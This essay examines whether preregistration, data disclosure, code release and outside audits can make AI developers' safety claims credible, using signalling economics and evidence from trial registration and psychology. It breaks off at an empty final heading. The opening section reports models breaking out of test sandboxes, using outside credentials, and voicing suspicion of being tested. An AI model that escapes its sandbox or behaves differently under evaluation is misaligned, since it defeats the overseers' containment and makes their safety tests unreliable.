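# Can code release, data disclosure and preregistration make AI developers' safety claims credible?

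## Safety reports and what makes a signal credible

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a document with each new model, describing how they tested it and what dangers they found. Developers call this document a system card or a model card; here, "model report" means either. Its most important statements are safety claims: that the model falls below some danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that it is fit for release. The developer bases these claims mostly on tests that it designed, ran and scored itself. Readers can seldom check the results, so they look for signals, which are visible features of a report or its author that let them infer a quality they cannot see. Examples include a plan that the developer registered before testing and a review by an outside organisation. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when such signals are credible.

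### Model reports and their readers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It briefly describes the training data, then reports tests of the model's usefulness for chemical and biological weapons, its ability to automate AI research, its skill at cyberattacks, its responses to harmful requests and its tendency to deceive or evade oversight. The summary contains the main safety claims. On biology, Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic also includes unfavourable findings, such as an outside tester's observation that the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment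 it was working in, and read files outside it.

A report can change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the part on alignment six days later, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Few people read safety reports from end to end. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz does, and complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had left unclear what higher biology score would have crossed its threshold. Many others learn of the safety claims second-hand. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a trade news item, reports in one sentence that Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, then names three organisations that tested the model before release. Investors have money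 at stake but often lack the means to judge such claims. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

A sceptical reader can't simply repeat the tests. In one result that Help Net Security relays, Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. To repeat this, an outsider would need the scenarios, the sandbox, the exact settings and the models. Anthropic limits direct access to its Mythos models to customers it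 has vetted, and it runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. It trains on a proprietary mix of data, so an outsider cannot look for train-test overlap, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. It also says it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published set of questions about weapons could help people who would misuse it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details are legitimately confidential, but find that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader see whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. Even an exact rerun of a test might not show how a model behaves in real use. The outputs of both 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude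 model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

### Four signals

**Preregistration** is a time-stamped record of a study's questions, methods and analysis, which the researchers file before they know the results. Readers can compare the record with the finished study to see whether the researchers changed their main question after seeing the results. Researchers in medicine and psychology have used preregistration long enough to measure how well it works.

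**Data disclosure** means publishing the material behind a result, such as the test questions, the model's answers, the graders' scores, or an account of what went into training. Others can then recompute the figures and look for mistakes, though they cannot see tests that the developer ran and did not report.

**Releasing code or weights** lets outsiders rerun the test. The code is the program that ran the test or analysis, and the weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. The release helps only if the developer used the same code and model in its own test.

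In an **outside evaluation**, an organisation other than the developer tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence, often under a confidentiality agreement. The reader then relies on the evaluator, whose access, funding and freedom to publish matter as much as its skill.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable disclosure

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. In its summary of the Astra report, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. OpenAI has test results to support that sentence, but a company with no results could have written it just as easily. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* compares the AI market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When good and bad products are marketed in the same language, buyers who cannot tell them apart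 discount every claim equally, so a careful seller earns nothing extra for its care.

A costly signal avoids this problem because sending it is a greater burden for a careless sender than for a careful one, so readers can infer something about the sender from the choice to send it. Verifiable disclosure informs readers through its content. The sender can withhold the evidence but cannot falsify it, because someone can check it.

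Vines and Kaube, who founded companies that serve research publishing, compare open data, preregistration and shared code to the peacock's tail, which only a bird in prime condition can grow. One reader of their essay pointed out that mimicry is common in nature and feared that journals would turn such signals into an "honesty score" of the kind authors learn to game. Another worried about pointless extra labour and compared it to the computing work that some blockchains require. Vines replied that the signals they had in mind are things diligent researchers already do, and that a reader who opens a data file and finds a mess has learned something about the manuscript.

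That reply also explains why disclosure is harder for some teams than for others. A team that kept clean records and wrote down its plan can publish both in an afternoon, but a team that did neither must fabricate them and risk being caught.

### The signalling condition

Spence (1973) worked out the logic for hiring in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer cannot tell which applicants will produce 1 and which will produce 2. In Spence's example, education makes nobody more productive, but *y* units of it cost a low-productivity applicant *y* and a high-productivity applicant only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. Low-productivity applicants will not meet the requirement if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** > 1. High-productivity applicants will meet it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore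 sorts the applicants perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 makes it more expensive to meet without improving the sorting, so a more expensive signal is not necessarily a better one.

For a developer's safety claim, let *B* be what it is worth to the developer that readers believe it. The signal separates careful developers from careless ones when

cost to the careful < *B* < cost to the careless.

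Spence counts signaling costs broadly, including time and psychological strain. For a company, the largest cost may be the damage it suffers if someone exposes a false signal, so the total should include the expected penalty, which is the probability of exposure multiplied by that damage. *Trust or Check?* (2026) supports including this penalty. In its game-theoretic model of developers and users, unsafe development becomes attractive once the burden of complying exceeds the expected penalty for being caught, even if users monitor closely at the start.

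Suppose a developer gains 4 from being believed and loses 1 by publishing full test records. A careless developer's records are partly invented, so if it publishes, it also has a 50% chance of being exposed and losing another 10. Its expected loss is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The careful developer gains 4 − 1 = 3 by publishing, while the careless one would lose 2 on average and so doesn't publish. A reader who sees the records can therefore infer that the developer was careful.

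If scrutiny weakens and the risk of exposure falls to 20%, the careless developer's cost drops to 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. It now gains 1 by sending the signal, so both developers send it. The records look the same as before, and the signal still costs the careless developer three times as much as the careful one, but a reader can no longer use it to tell them apart. A rise in *B* would have the same effect. If a reputation for safety came to be worth 7, the careless developer would send the signal even at the original cost of 6.

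The collapse is complete only if readers keep taking the signal at face value. Suppose instead that they discount it as fakes spread, and that the value of being believed falls in proportion to their confidence. With equal numbers of careful and careless developers, the market settles when one in three careless developers sends the signal and readers are 75% confident that a sender is careful. Being believed is then worth 3, exactly what faking costs, so no other careless developer gains by faking it. If faking costs less than 2, every careless developer sends the signal, and even wary readers cannot use it to tell careful developers from careless ones.

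Two features of Spence's model limit how well it applies to AI developers. First, a difference in cost between senders is necessary but not sufficient, because a signal of the right size must also be available. If applicants could buy only one or three units of education, one unit would not distinguish the able from the rest, and three would be too expensive even for the able. A developer that must choose between issuing a press release and giving away its weights may be in the same position. Second, Spence assumed that senders appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation. AI developers are few and publish repeatedly, so they have a reputation to lose, but they lose it only if someone discovers that a claim was false.

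### Likelihood ratios

Real signals rarely separate good work from bad perfectly. The likelihood ratio measures how informative a signal is by dividing how often it appears with good work by how often it appears with bad work. If 90% of careful developers publish their test records and 30% of careless ones do, the ratio is 90/30 = 3.

If half of 200 developers are careful, and 90 careful and 30 careless developers publish their records, a reader who sees published records can be 90/120 = 75% confident that the developer is careful. In odds, the reader's even prior of 1:1 becomes 3:1, because careful developers are three times as likely to publish. The result also depends on the prior. A reader who began by thinking that only one developer in five was careful would go from odds of 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%, and should still think the developer is more likely careless than careful.

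If two signals are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 9, which would raise an even prior to 90%. But independence is a strong assumption. A large communications budget may be the reason a company displays every available marker, and a reader who multiplies the ratios will then count one piece of evidence several times.

The absence of a signal is also informative. In the example, 10 careful and 70 careless developers publish nothing, so the chance that a silent developer is careful is 10/80, or 12.5%.

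### Silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, extended this reasoning to verifiable disclosure. Suppose five developers have test results worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a reader, and each can show its result at no cost but cannot forge it. If all stay silent, the reader assumes the average, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 do better by disclosing. The reader then knows that the silent ones average 2, so the developer with 3 discloses as well. The remaining two average 1.5, so the developer with 2 also discloses. Only the worst stays silent, and the reader can infer its result. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked, developers would disclose without a law requiring them to.

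In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders with private information chose whether to reveal it to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback, so senders benefited from withholding bad news. Professional analysts may do better than the participants in this simple game, but readers of model reports get little of the feedback that might make them more sceptical, since an omitted result may never come to light. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret nondisclosure.

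An AI developer's silence is also weaker evidence of bad results than it is in the theory, because it can have innocent explanations. The developer may never have run the test, or the result may be dangerous to publish. Candour can also harm a good developer more than silence harms a bad one. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in incident reporting, where a company that reports its own failures harms its reputation and has little reason to do so if it cannot trust competitors to report theirs. Readers can most confidently take silence as bad news when the developer clearly has the result, could publish it safely, and has published the same measure for earlier models.

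### When a signal comes apart from quality

Decoupling occurs when senders still display a signal but it no longer tracks the quality it stood for, so its likelihood ratio has fallen to about 1. Spence found that such a state can last. Suppose half the applicants have a productivity of 1 and half have a productivity of 2, and the employer treats anyone without a diploma as low-productivity and anyone with one as average. Applicants with the diploma then earn 1.5 and the rest earn 1, so everyone buys it as long as it costs less than 0.5. The employer learns nothing from the diploma, but an applicant who went without it would be worse off. Model reports could drift into the same condition, with developers judged harshly for not publishing one even though publishing one is little evidence of safety.

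A signal can be forged, as when some disreputable journals claim to carry out peer review but do not. A genuine signal can also mean less than readers suppose. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a system that lets a developer prove cryptographically that a specific open-source guardrail, a program meant to keep an AI agent's behaviour safe, ran when the agent produced a response. The system detected tampering in simulated attacks, but the paper warns against advertising it as proof of safety, because a valid proof establishes only that the guardrail ran.

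Incentives may push in the same direction. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that as AI firms gain users, they benefit more from making their systems' output seem trustworthy, for example through fluency and confidence, than from making it easy to verify. The argument is theoretical and concerns what AI systems tell users, so it applies to corporate reports only by analogy.

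### What scientists and AI researchers have asked for

Jamieson, McNutt and colleagues (2019), in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, grouped signals for individual studies under competence, integrity and benevolence. Competence covers preregistration of studies that test a hypothesis, independent statistical review, validated laboratory materials, and data that readers can reach through a permanent link. Integrity covers disclosure of competing interests, open data and materials, verified identities for peer reviewers, and ethics approval. Benevolence covers published expressions of concern, and retractions when the results do not support the conclusions. They say that none of these signals is fail-safe on its own.

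They also say that a strong signal carries one clear message and suits its readers, who cannot miss it or mistake what it refers to. It is hard to counterfeit, for instance because it links to a certificate that someone other than the sender can verify. It also comes from a trusted source with no conflict of interest. A developer's published report on its own model does not meet this last condition, however carefully the company prepared it.

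Jamieson and colleagues report a 2019 telephone survey of 1,253 US adults about what matters to them in deciding whether to believe a scientific finding. Open data and methods mattered to 68%, disclosure of funders to 63%, and publication in a peer-reviewed journal to 55%. Only 7% of those approached responded. The survey measured what people say persuades them, so it cannot show whether studies with open data are more reliable.

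For AI, the fullest early list came from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. A promise to act in line with society's interests is hard to test, but a promise to follow a stated protocol for handling data is easier. They say AI developers are hard to check partly because the field is complex and moves fast, and perhaps most of all because developers' claims are too vague to assess with the information they make public.

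Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, covering institutions, software and hardware. For institutions, they proposed a task force on third-party auditing, "red team" exercises in which testers play the attacker, bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents. For software, they proposed audit trails (records of how a developer built and ran a system), research into how models reach their outputs, and tools that protect privacy during training. For hardware, they proposed secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing power so that academics can test industry's claims. They did not think verification would be enough alone, since some important claims cannot be verified. Avin and colleagues, restating the programme a year later, added that audits build trust only if failing one has meaningful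 consequences, which fits the signalling condition.

Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, sets a more demanding standard. Outsiders should have high confidence that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident or through lax security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it does not plan to do harm. But providing the evidence for this may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Among other remedies, Brundage proposes an international system to pay whistleblowers who reveal false claims, for example by reporting that a laboratory deceptively chose which model to show its auditors. If insiders can expect a reward for speaking, the risk of exposure rises, which gives a careless developer more reason not to send a false signal.

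By 2026 the emphasis had moved from publishing more to letting auditors see what companies cannot publish. Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable systems, and propose audits with deep, secure access to non-public information. They grade these audits on four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

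## Registering studies in advance in medicine and psychology

Medical journals began to require advance registration of clinical trials in 2005. Economists adopted the practice later, as did psychologists after many published findings in their field had failed to replicate. Researchers have since compared many registered plans with the papers that followed. Some kinds of registration are associated with clear changes in what researchers report, and others with no visible difference.

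### How repeated testing produces false findings

Suppose that a drug does nothing, and a researcher tests its effect on 20 unrelated outcomes. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if a useless drug would produce one that extreme no more than 5% of the time. Each test therefore has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing, and the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is

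1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

A researcher who reports only the successful test can thus announce a false discovery almost two-thirds of the time without inventing any data. Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the figure, but even five independent tests give a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

Readers could allow for this if they knew how many tests the researcher had run. With 20 tests, a stricter threshold of 0.25% for each would bring the overall risk of a false positive back to just under 5%. But a paper that presents one outcome looks the same whether the researcher examined one or 20. Readers can tell the difference by comparing the paper with a plan filed in advance.

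A positive result is much stronger evidence when the outcome was named in advance. A trial with one such outcome might have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16. A reader who began with even odds can then be 94% confident that the drug works. If the researcher could choose from 20 outcomes, a useless drug would produce at least one positive result 64% of the time. An effective drug would do so at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, and the reader's confidence should rise to no more than 61%.

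Researchers can bias their results without intending to deceive anyone. They have to decide when to stop collecting data, which participants to exclude and how to define the outcome, and several answers may be defensible. These choices are called researcher degrees of freedom, and adjusting them until a result becomes statistically significant is called p-hacking. A public registry also guards against studies going unnoticed when they are left unpublished because their results were disappointing. If a registered trial never leads to a paper, outsiders at least know that it took place.

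### From journal rule to legal duty

A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. The strongest early push for registration came from journals. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 only if the investigators had registered them before enrolling anyone (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016, *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*). Trials that had started recruiting earlier had until 13 September 2005 to register. Registrations then rose steeply.

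*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives the dates of the ethical and legal requirements that followed. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of ethics for medical research, has called for registration since 2008 and for the reporting of results since 2013. A US law of 2007, with detailed rules issued in 2016, requires the people responsible for certain trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The registry ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, but most of them fall outside the law, including observational studies and phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people. In the UK, registration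 became a legal duty on 28 April 2026.

Many investigators still register late. Dechartres and colleagues examined 322 trials from systematic reviews. Among the 133 that began after the journals' rule took effect, investigators had registered 52% on time and 17% not at all. Across the whole sample, which included older trials, they had registered 54 only after the primary completion date, when they might already have known the results. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined a later sample of 362 trials, which gastroenterology and liver journals published between 2017 and 2021. Investigators had registered 86% of these trials, but a fifth of those registrations were retrospective. Readers who see a registration number in a paper therefore need to check when the trial was registered.

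### The fall in positive results in large heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known before-and-after comparison. Kaplan and Irvin collected 55 large randomised trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They chose trials costing more than $500,000 a year because researchers publish nearly all trials of that size, so few disappointing results go unreported. For each trial they recalculated the effect on the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked.

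Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. A difference that large would be very unlikely if nothing had changed (p = 0.0005). Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier investigators could measure many outcomes and present whichever looked best as the main result. Almost a quarter of the earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. Among the 25 later trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If investigators had been free to present those measures as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the 57% for the earlier trials. The exact figure depends on how many of the 12 were also among the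 two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome.

Other things also changed around 2000. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, from 60% to 64%, which is evidence against the idea that new drugs faced tougher comparisons. Industry money is an unlikely cause, since it would be expected to favour positive results, and companies contributed funds or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. A shortage of promising drugs is also a doubtful cause, because nearly all the treatments had shown some benefit in earlier studies. Kaplan and Irvin take two other explanations more seriously. Routine heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. They conclude that their data cannot establish a cause.

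According to the paper's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, some as early as 1991. In many cases, then, the investigators registered the trial after it had begun but before publishing it. Late registration could still have stopped them from changing the main outcome at the last moment, but it was not the advance commitment that the paper's main comparison suggests.

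Null results are also common in very large trials across medicine. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 such trials and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. By comparison, the heart trials' 57% looks high and their 8% looks low.

### Registered and unregistered trials compared

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period. Dechartres and colleagues did this within meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same treatment. They found a ratio of odds ratios of 0.81, where a value below 1 suggests that treatments looked better in trials registered late or not at all. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so the data are compatible with no difference. The trials without advance registration were also much smaller, with a median of 87 patients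 against 242, and small trials often report larger effects for other reasons.

*Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence that published trials with and without registration differed in how often they reported positive findings, even after accounting for the timing of registration. Among 169 acupuncture trials in *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*, 52.7% of the registered trials and 55.9% of the unregistered ones had a significant main result. Trials registered in advance, however, had significant main results more often than the rest (57.8% compared with 51.4%).

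These findings are consistent with Kaplan and Irvin's if registration improves researchers' conduct but doesn't help readers tell careful researchers from careless ones. A rule that binds everyone may make all trials more honest, but careless investigators comply too, so readers learn little from a particular trial's compliance. Registration may also have done little in either case, and the heart trials may have changed for other reasons. Choosing between these explanations requires comparing the registry entries with the papers.

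### The COMPare audit

In late 2015 a team at the University of Oxford checked whether published trials reported the outcomes that investigators had specified before the trials began. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covered all 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals. The team took the prespecified outcomes from the full protocol where they could find one and from the registry entry otherwise. They then searched each paper for those outcomes and for new ones.

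The team's standard was CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT lets investigators change their outcomes after a trial has begun, as long as they declare and explain the changes in the paper. The team therefore counted a declared change as correct reporting.

The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy that broke the guidelines. For each of these trials, the team sent the journal a short factual letter that did not speculate about motives, and put its full working online. The journals published 23 of the letters.

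| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5, all online |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The 87% includes trials whose only fault was a missing or added secondary outcome, and the team counted each time at which investigators measured something as a separate outcome. A smaller share, 19% of trials, left out at least one primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had some discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies examined whether the switching favoured significant results, and found that it did in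 half the trials.

The editors' replies show that the registered plans had little force. The *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although CONSORT listed it as an endorser. Both it and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every outcome, yet both published papers that included unplanned outcomes. *JAMA* considered errors in a registry entry more a matter for the registry's managers. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters but left the trials' authors to answer them and never gave its own view. *Annals* published an 850-word critique of the project and posted a warning to readers under the team's comments.

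The *Annals* editors raised a serious objection, arguing that plans can turn out to be poor, that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that judging a trial takes more than matching two lists. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT already allows authors to improve on their plans and asks them to declare the changes. They added that none of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available protocol written before the trial, so the registry was the only public record of what the investigators had intended.

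In a companion paper on the researchers' replies, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that 20 teams answered the 23 published letters. One team, which had tested drugs for resistant high blood pressure, argued that it had fixed its outcomes before "unblinding", the point at which investigators learn which patients received which treatment. This defence has some merit, because investigators who can't tell the groups apart can't pick the outcome on which one group did better. But readers can't judge whether a change was harmless if the paper doesn't mention it.

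Goldacre and his co-authors were a party to the dispute they were judging, so their account of the editors' errors deserves some caution. Their data are easier to trust, because they published every coding sheet and the trial authors and journal editors had strong reasons to find mistakes. By the team's own count, those critics established two errors among 756 discrepancies. The project led to one formal correction of a trial's reporting, in the *BMJ*, and one correction to a data-sharing statement, in *Annals*.

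### Trials that never report their results

Investigators can also break a registered commitment by reporting nothing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed the first 4,209 trials whose results were due under the detailed US rules. Sponsors, the organisations responsible for the trials, submitted results within the one-year limit for 41% of them. By September 2019, they had submitted results for 64%, including late submissions. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

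Newer figures suggest that the gap remains large. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, found that 29.6% of the trials that are very probably covered by it and past their deadline had no reported results (FDA, 2026). On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In the UK, researchers on two thirds of the studies that finished in 2023 had either not published results in a public registry or not told the Health Research Authority that they had, according to the authority's newsletter (HRA, 2026).

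The FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year's delay. But *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) found no sign on the agency's website that it had imposed such a fine in the previous five years. By late April, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The agency's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight recipients of formal notices and no penalties. In October the agency sent letters to two more companies, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). On this record, the chance of being fined, and therefore the expected fine, has been close to zero.

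People who know the system disagree about why results go missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, say that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. DeVito and colleagues' data fit the second view fairly well. The odds that a trial met the reporting deadline were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and about 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. An organisation with a compliance department is likely to meet the deadline whatever its results. A missing result is therefore weaker evidence that the trial went badly than it would be if every sponsor were well organised, but doctors lack the information either way.

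### Registered Reports in psychology

Psychologists turned to preregistration after a series of failed replications. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, summarises the largest early project, in which a consortium repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large. Researchers can now file a plan on free websites in a few minutes or hours. One such site, OSF Registries, holds more than 100,000 public registrations.

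A Registered Report commits the journal as well as the researchers, unlike a plan on a website, which commits only its author. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Researchers submit their question, methods and analysis before collecting any data. Reviewers criticise the plan and may ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it undertakes to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers keep to the plan. They have less reason to hunt for a significant result because they no longer need one to get published.

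In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Part of this gap might reflect which studies authors choose to submit. Many Registered Reports repeat earlier work whose results someone already doubts, so Scheel and colleagues separated the replications from the original studies. They found support for the hypothesis in 39% of the replications and 50% of the original studies, both far below the 96% in ordinary papers. Authors may still save their riskiest ideas for a format that guarantees publication, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from less p-hacking. But the 96% figure is hard to believe even without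 the comparison. Psychologists could reach it honestly only if they were right about almost every hypothesis they tested and ran studies large enough to detect almost every real effect.

Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. *Preregistration in Practice*, by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues, matched 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or prize for preregistration with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed. But the paper did not find that they had fewer positive results or smaller effects. A reader could therefore take the badge as a sign of a larger study, but not as evidence that the researchers avoided p-hacking.

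It is also unclear whether researchers trust a study more when it is preregistered. Field and colleagues showed researchers a fictional experiment on caffeine and varied whether its author had preregistered it. A pilot study had strongly suggested that preregistration increases trust. The full study was inconclusive, largely because 68% of those who completed it failed checks on whether they had taken in the description, leaving 209 participants. The journal published it anyway because it was a Registered Report, whereas under the usual system readers might have seen only the pilot.

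### Detailed plans in economics

Economists can test more directly what a plan must contain, because their main registry lets researchers register an experiment without a full analysis plan. Some registrations contain little more than a description of the study and its main outcomes, while others include a pre-analysis plan that sets out the exact variables, statistical models and rules for excluding data.

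Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and colleagues used this variation in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised experiments published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Each statistic measures how far a result lies from zero, relative to its margin of error. A value of 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold. If researchers report everything they find, values just above 1.96 should be about as common as values just below. A surplus just above suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until they crossed the threshold, or that journals rejected results that fell below it.

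Preregistered experiments showed about as much p-hacking as unregistered ones, but those with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less. This makes sense, because a researcher who has registered only the topic and the main outcome can still choose among many ways to measure and analyse that outcome.

Careful economists may also be more likely to write a full plan, in which case the plan did not cause the better results. This matters to a journal considering whether to require plans, since careless authors might write bad ones. It matters less to a reader deciding which of two existing papers to believe, because a detailed plan is informative whether it restrained the author or only showed that the author was careful, as long as careless authors do not start imitating such plans with little effort.

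### Papers that depart from their plans

A detailed plan does little good if researchers can ignore it unnoticed. *Comparing Dream to Reality*, by Aline Claesen, Sara Gomes and colleagues, compared 27 preregistered studies with their plans. These were all the preregistered studies in articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two followed their plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all of its departures and nine disclosed none. The departures mostly concerned the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the statistical analysis, the same choices that make p-hacking possible.

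Many of these changes may have been sensible, for example when recruitment fell short or a planned test did not suit the data. Claesen and colleagues accept that following the plan is not always possible or even desirable, but they worry that readers who see the badge, which certified that a plan existed, will assume that the researchers followed it. These studies were among the first to carry the badge, and later authors may have become more careful.

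### A retracted paper on replicability

The most awkward case involves leading advocates of preregistration, including Brian Nosek, who co-founded the organisation that runs OSF Registries. In November 2023 he, John Protzko, Jon Krosnick and colleagues published *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then tried to replicate them, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. The replications succeeded 86% of the time, compared with about half in earlier projects. The authors concluded that these practices make findings more replicable.

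Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the paper with the project's records. The laboratories had preregistered individual experiments, but the main claim rested on an analysis across all of them, which the paper wrongly said they had preregistered too. The project had also begun with a different question, whether effects shrink as researchers repeat a study.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors upheld concerns that the authors had misdescribed what the project was designed to test, had chosen outcome measures and analyses when they already knew the data, and had reported the results incompletely. All the authors agreed to the retraction because the statements about preregistration were wrong, but disputed the other concerns. The 86% figure therefore lacked the protection against hindsight that the authors had claimed, and readers could find this out only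 by going through the project's files. The retraction does not show that rigorous methods fail to improve replication.

### What made some registrations work

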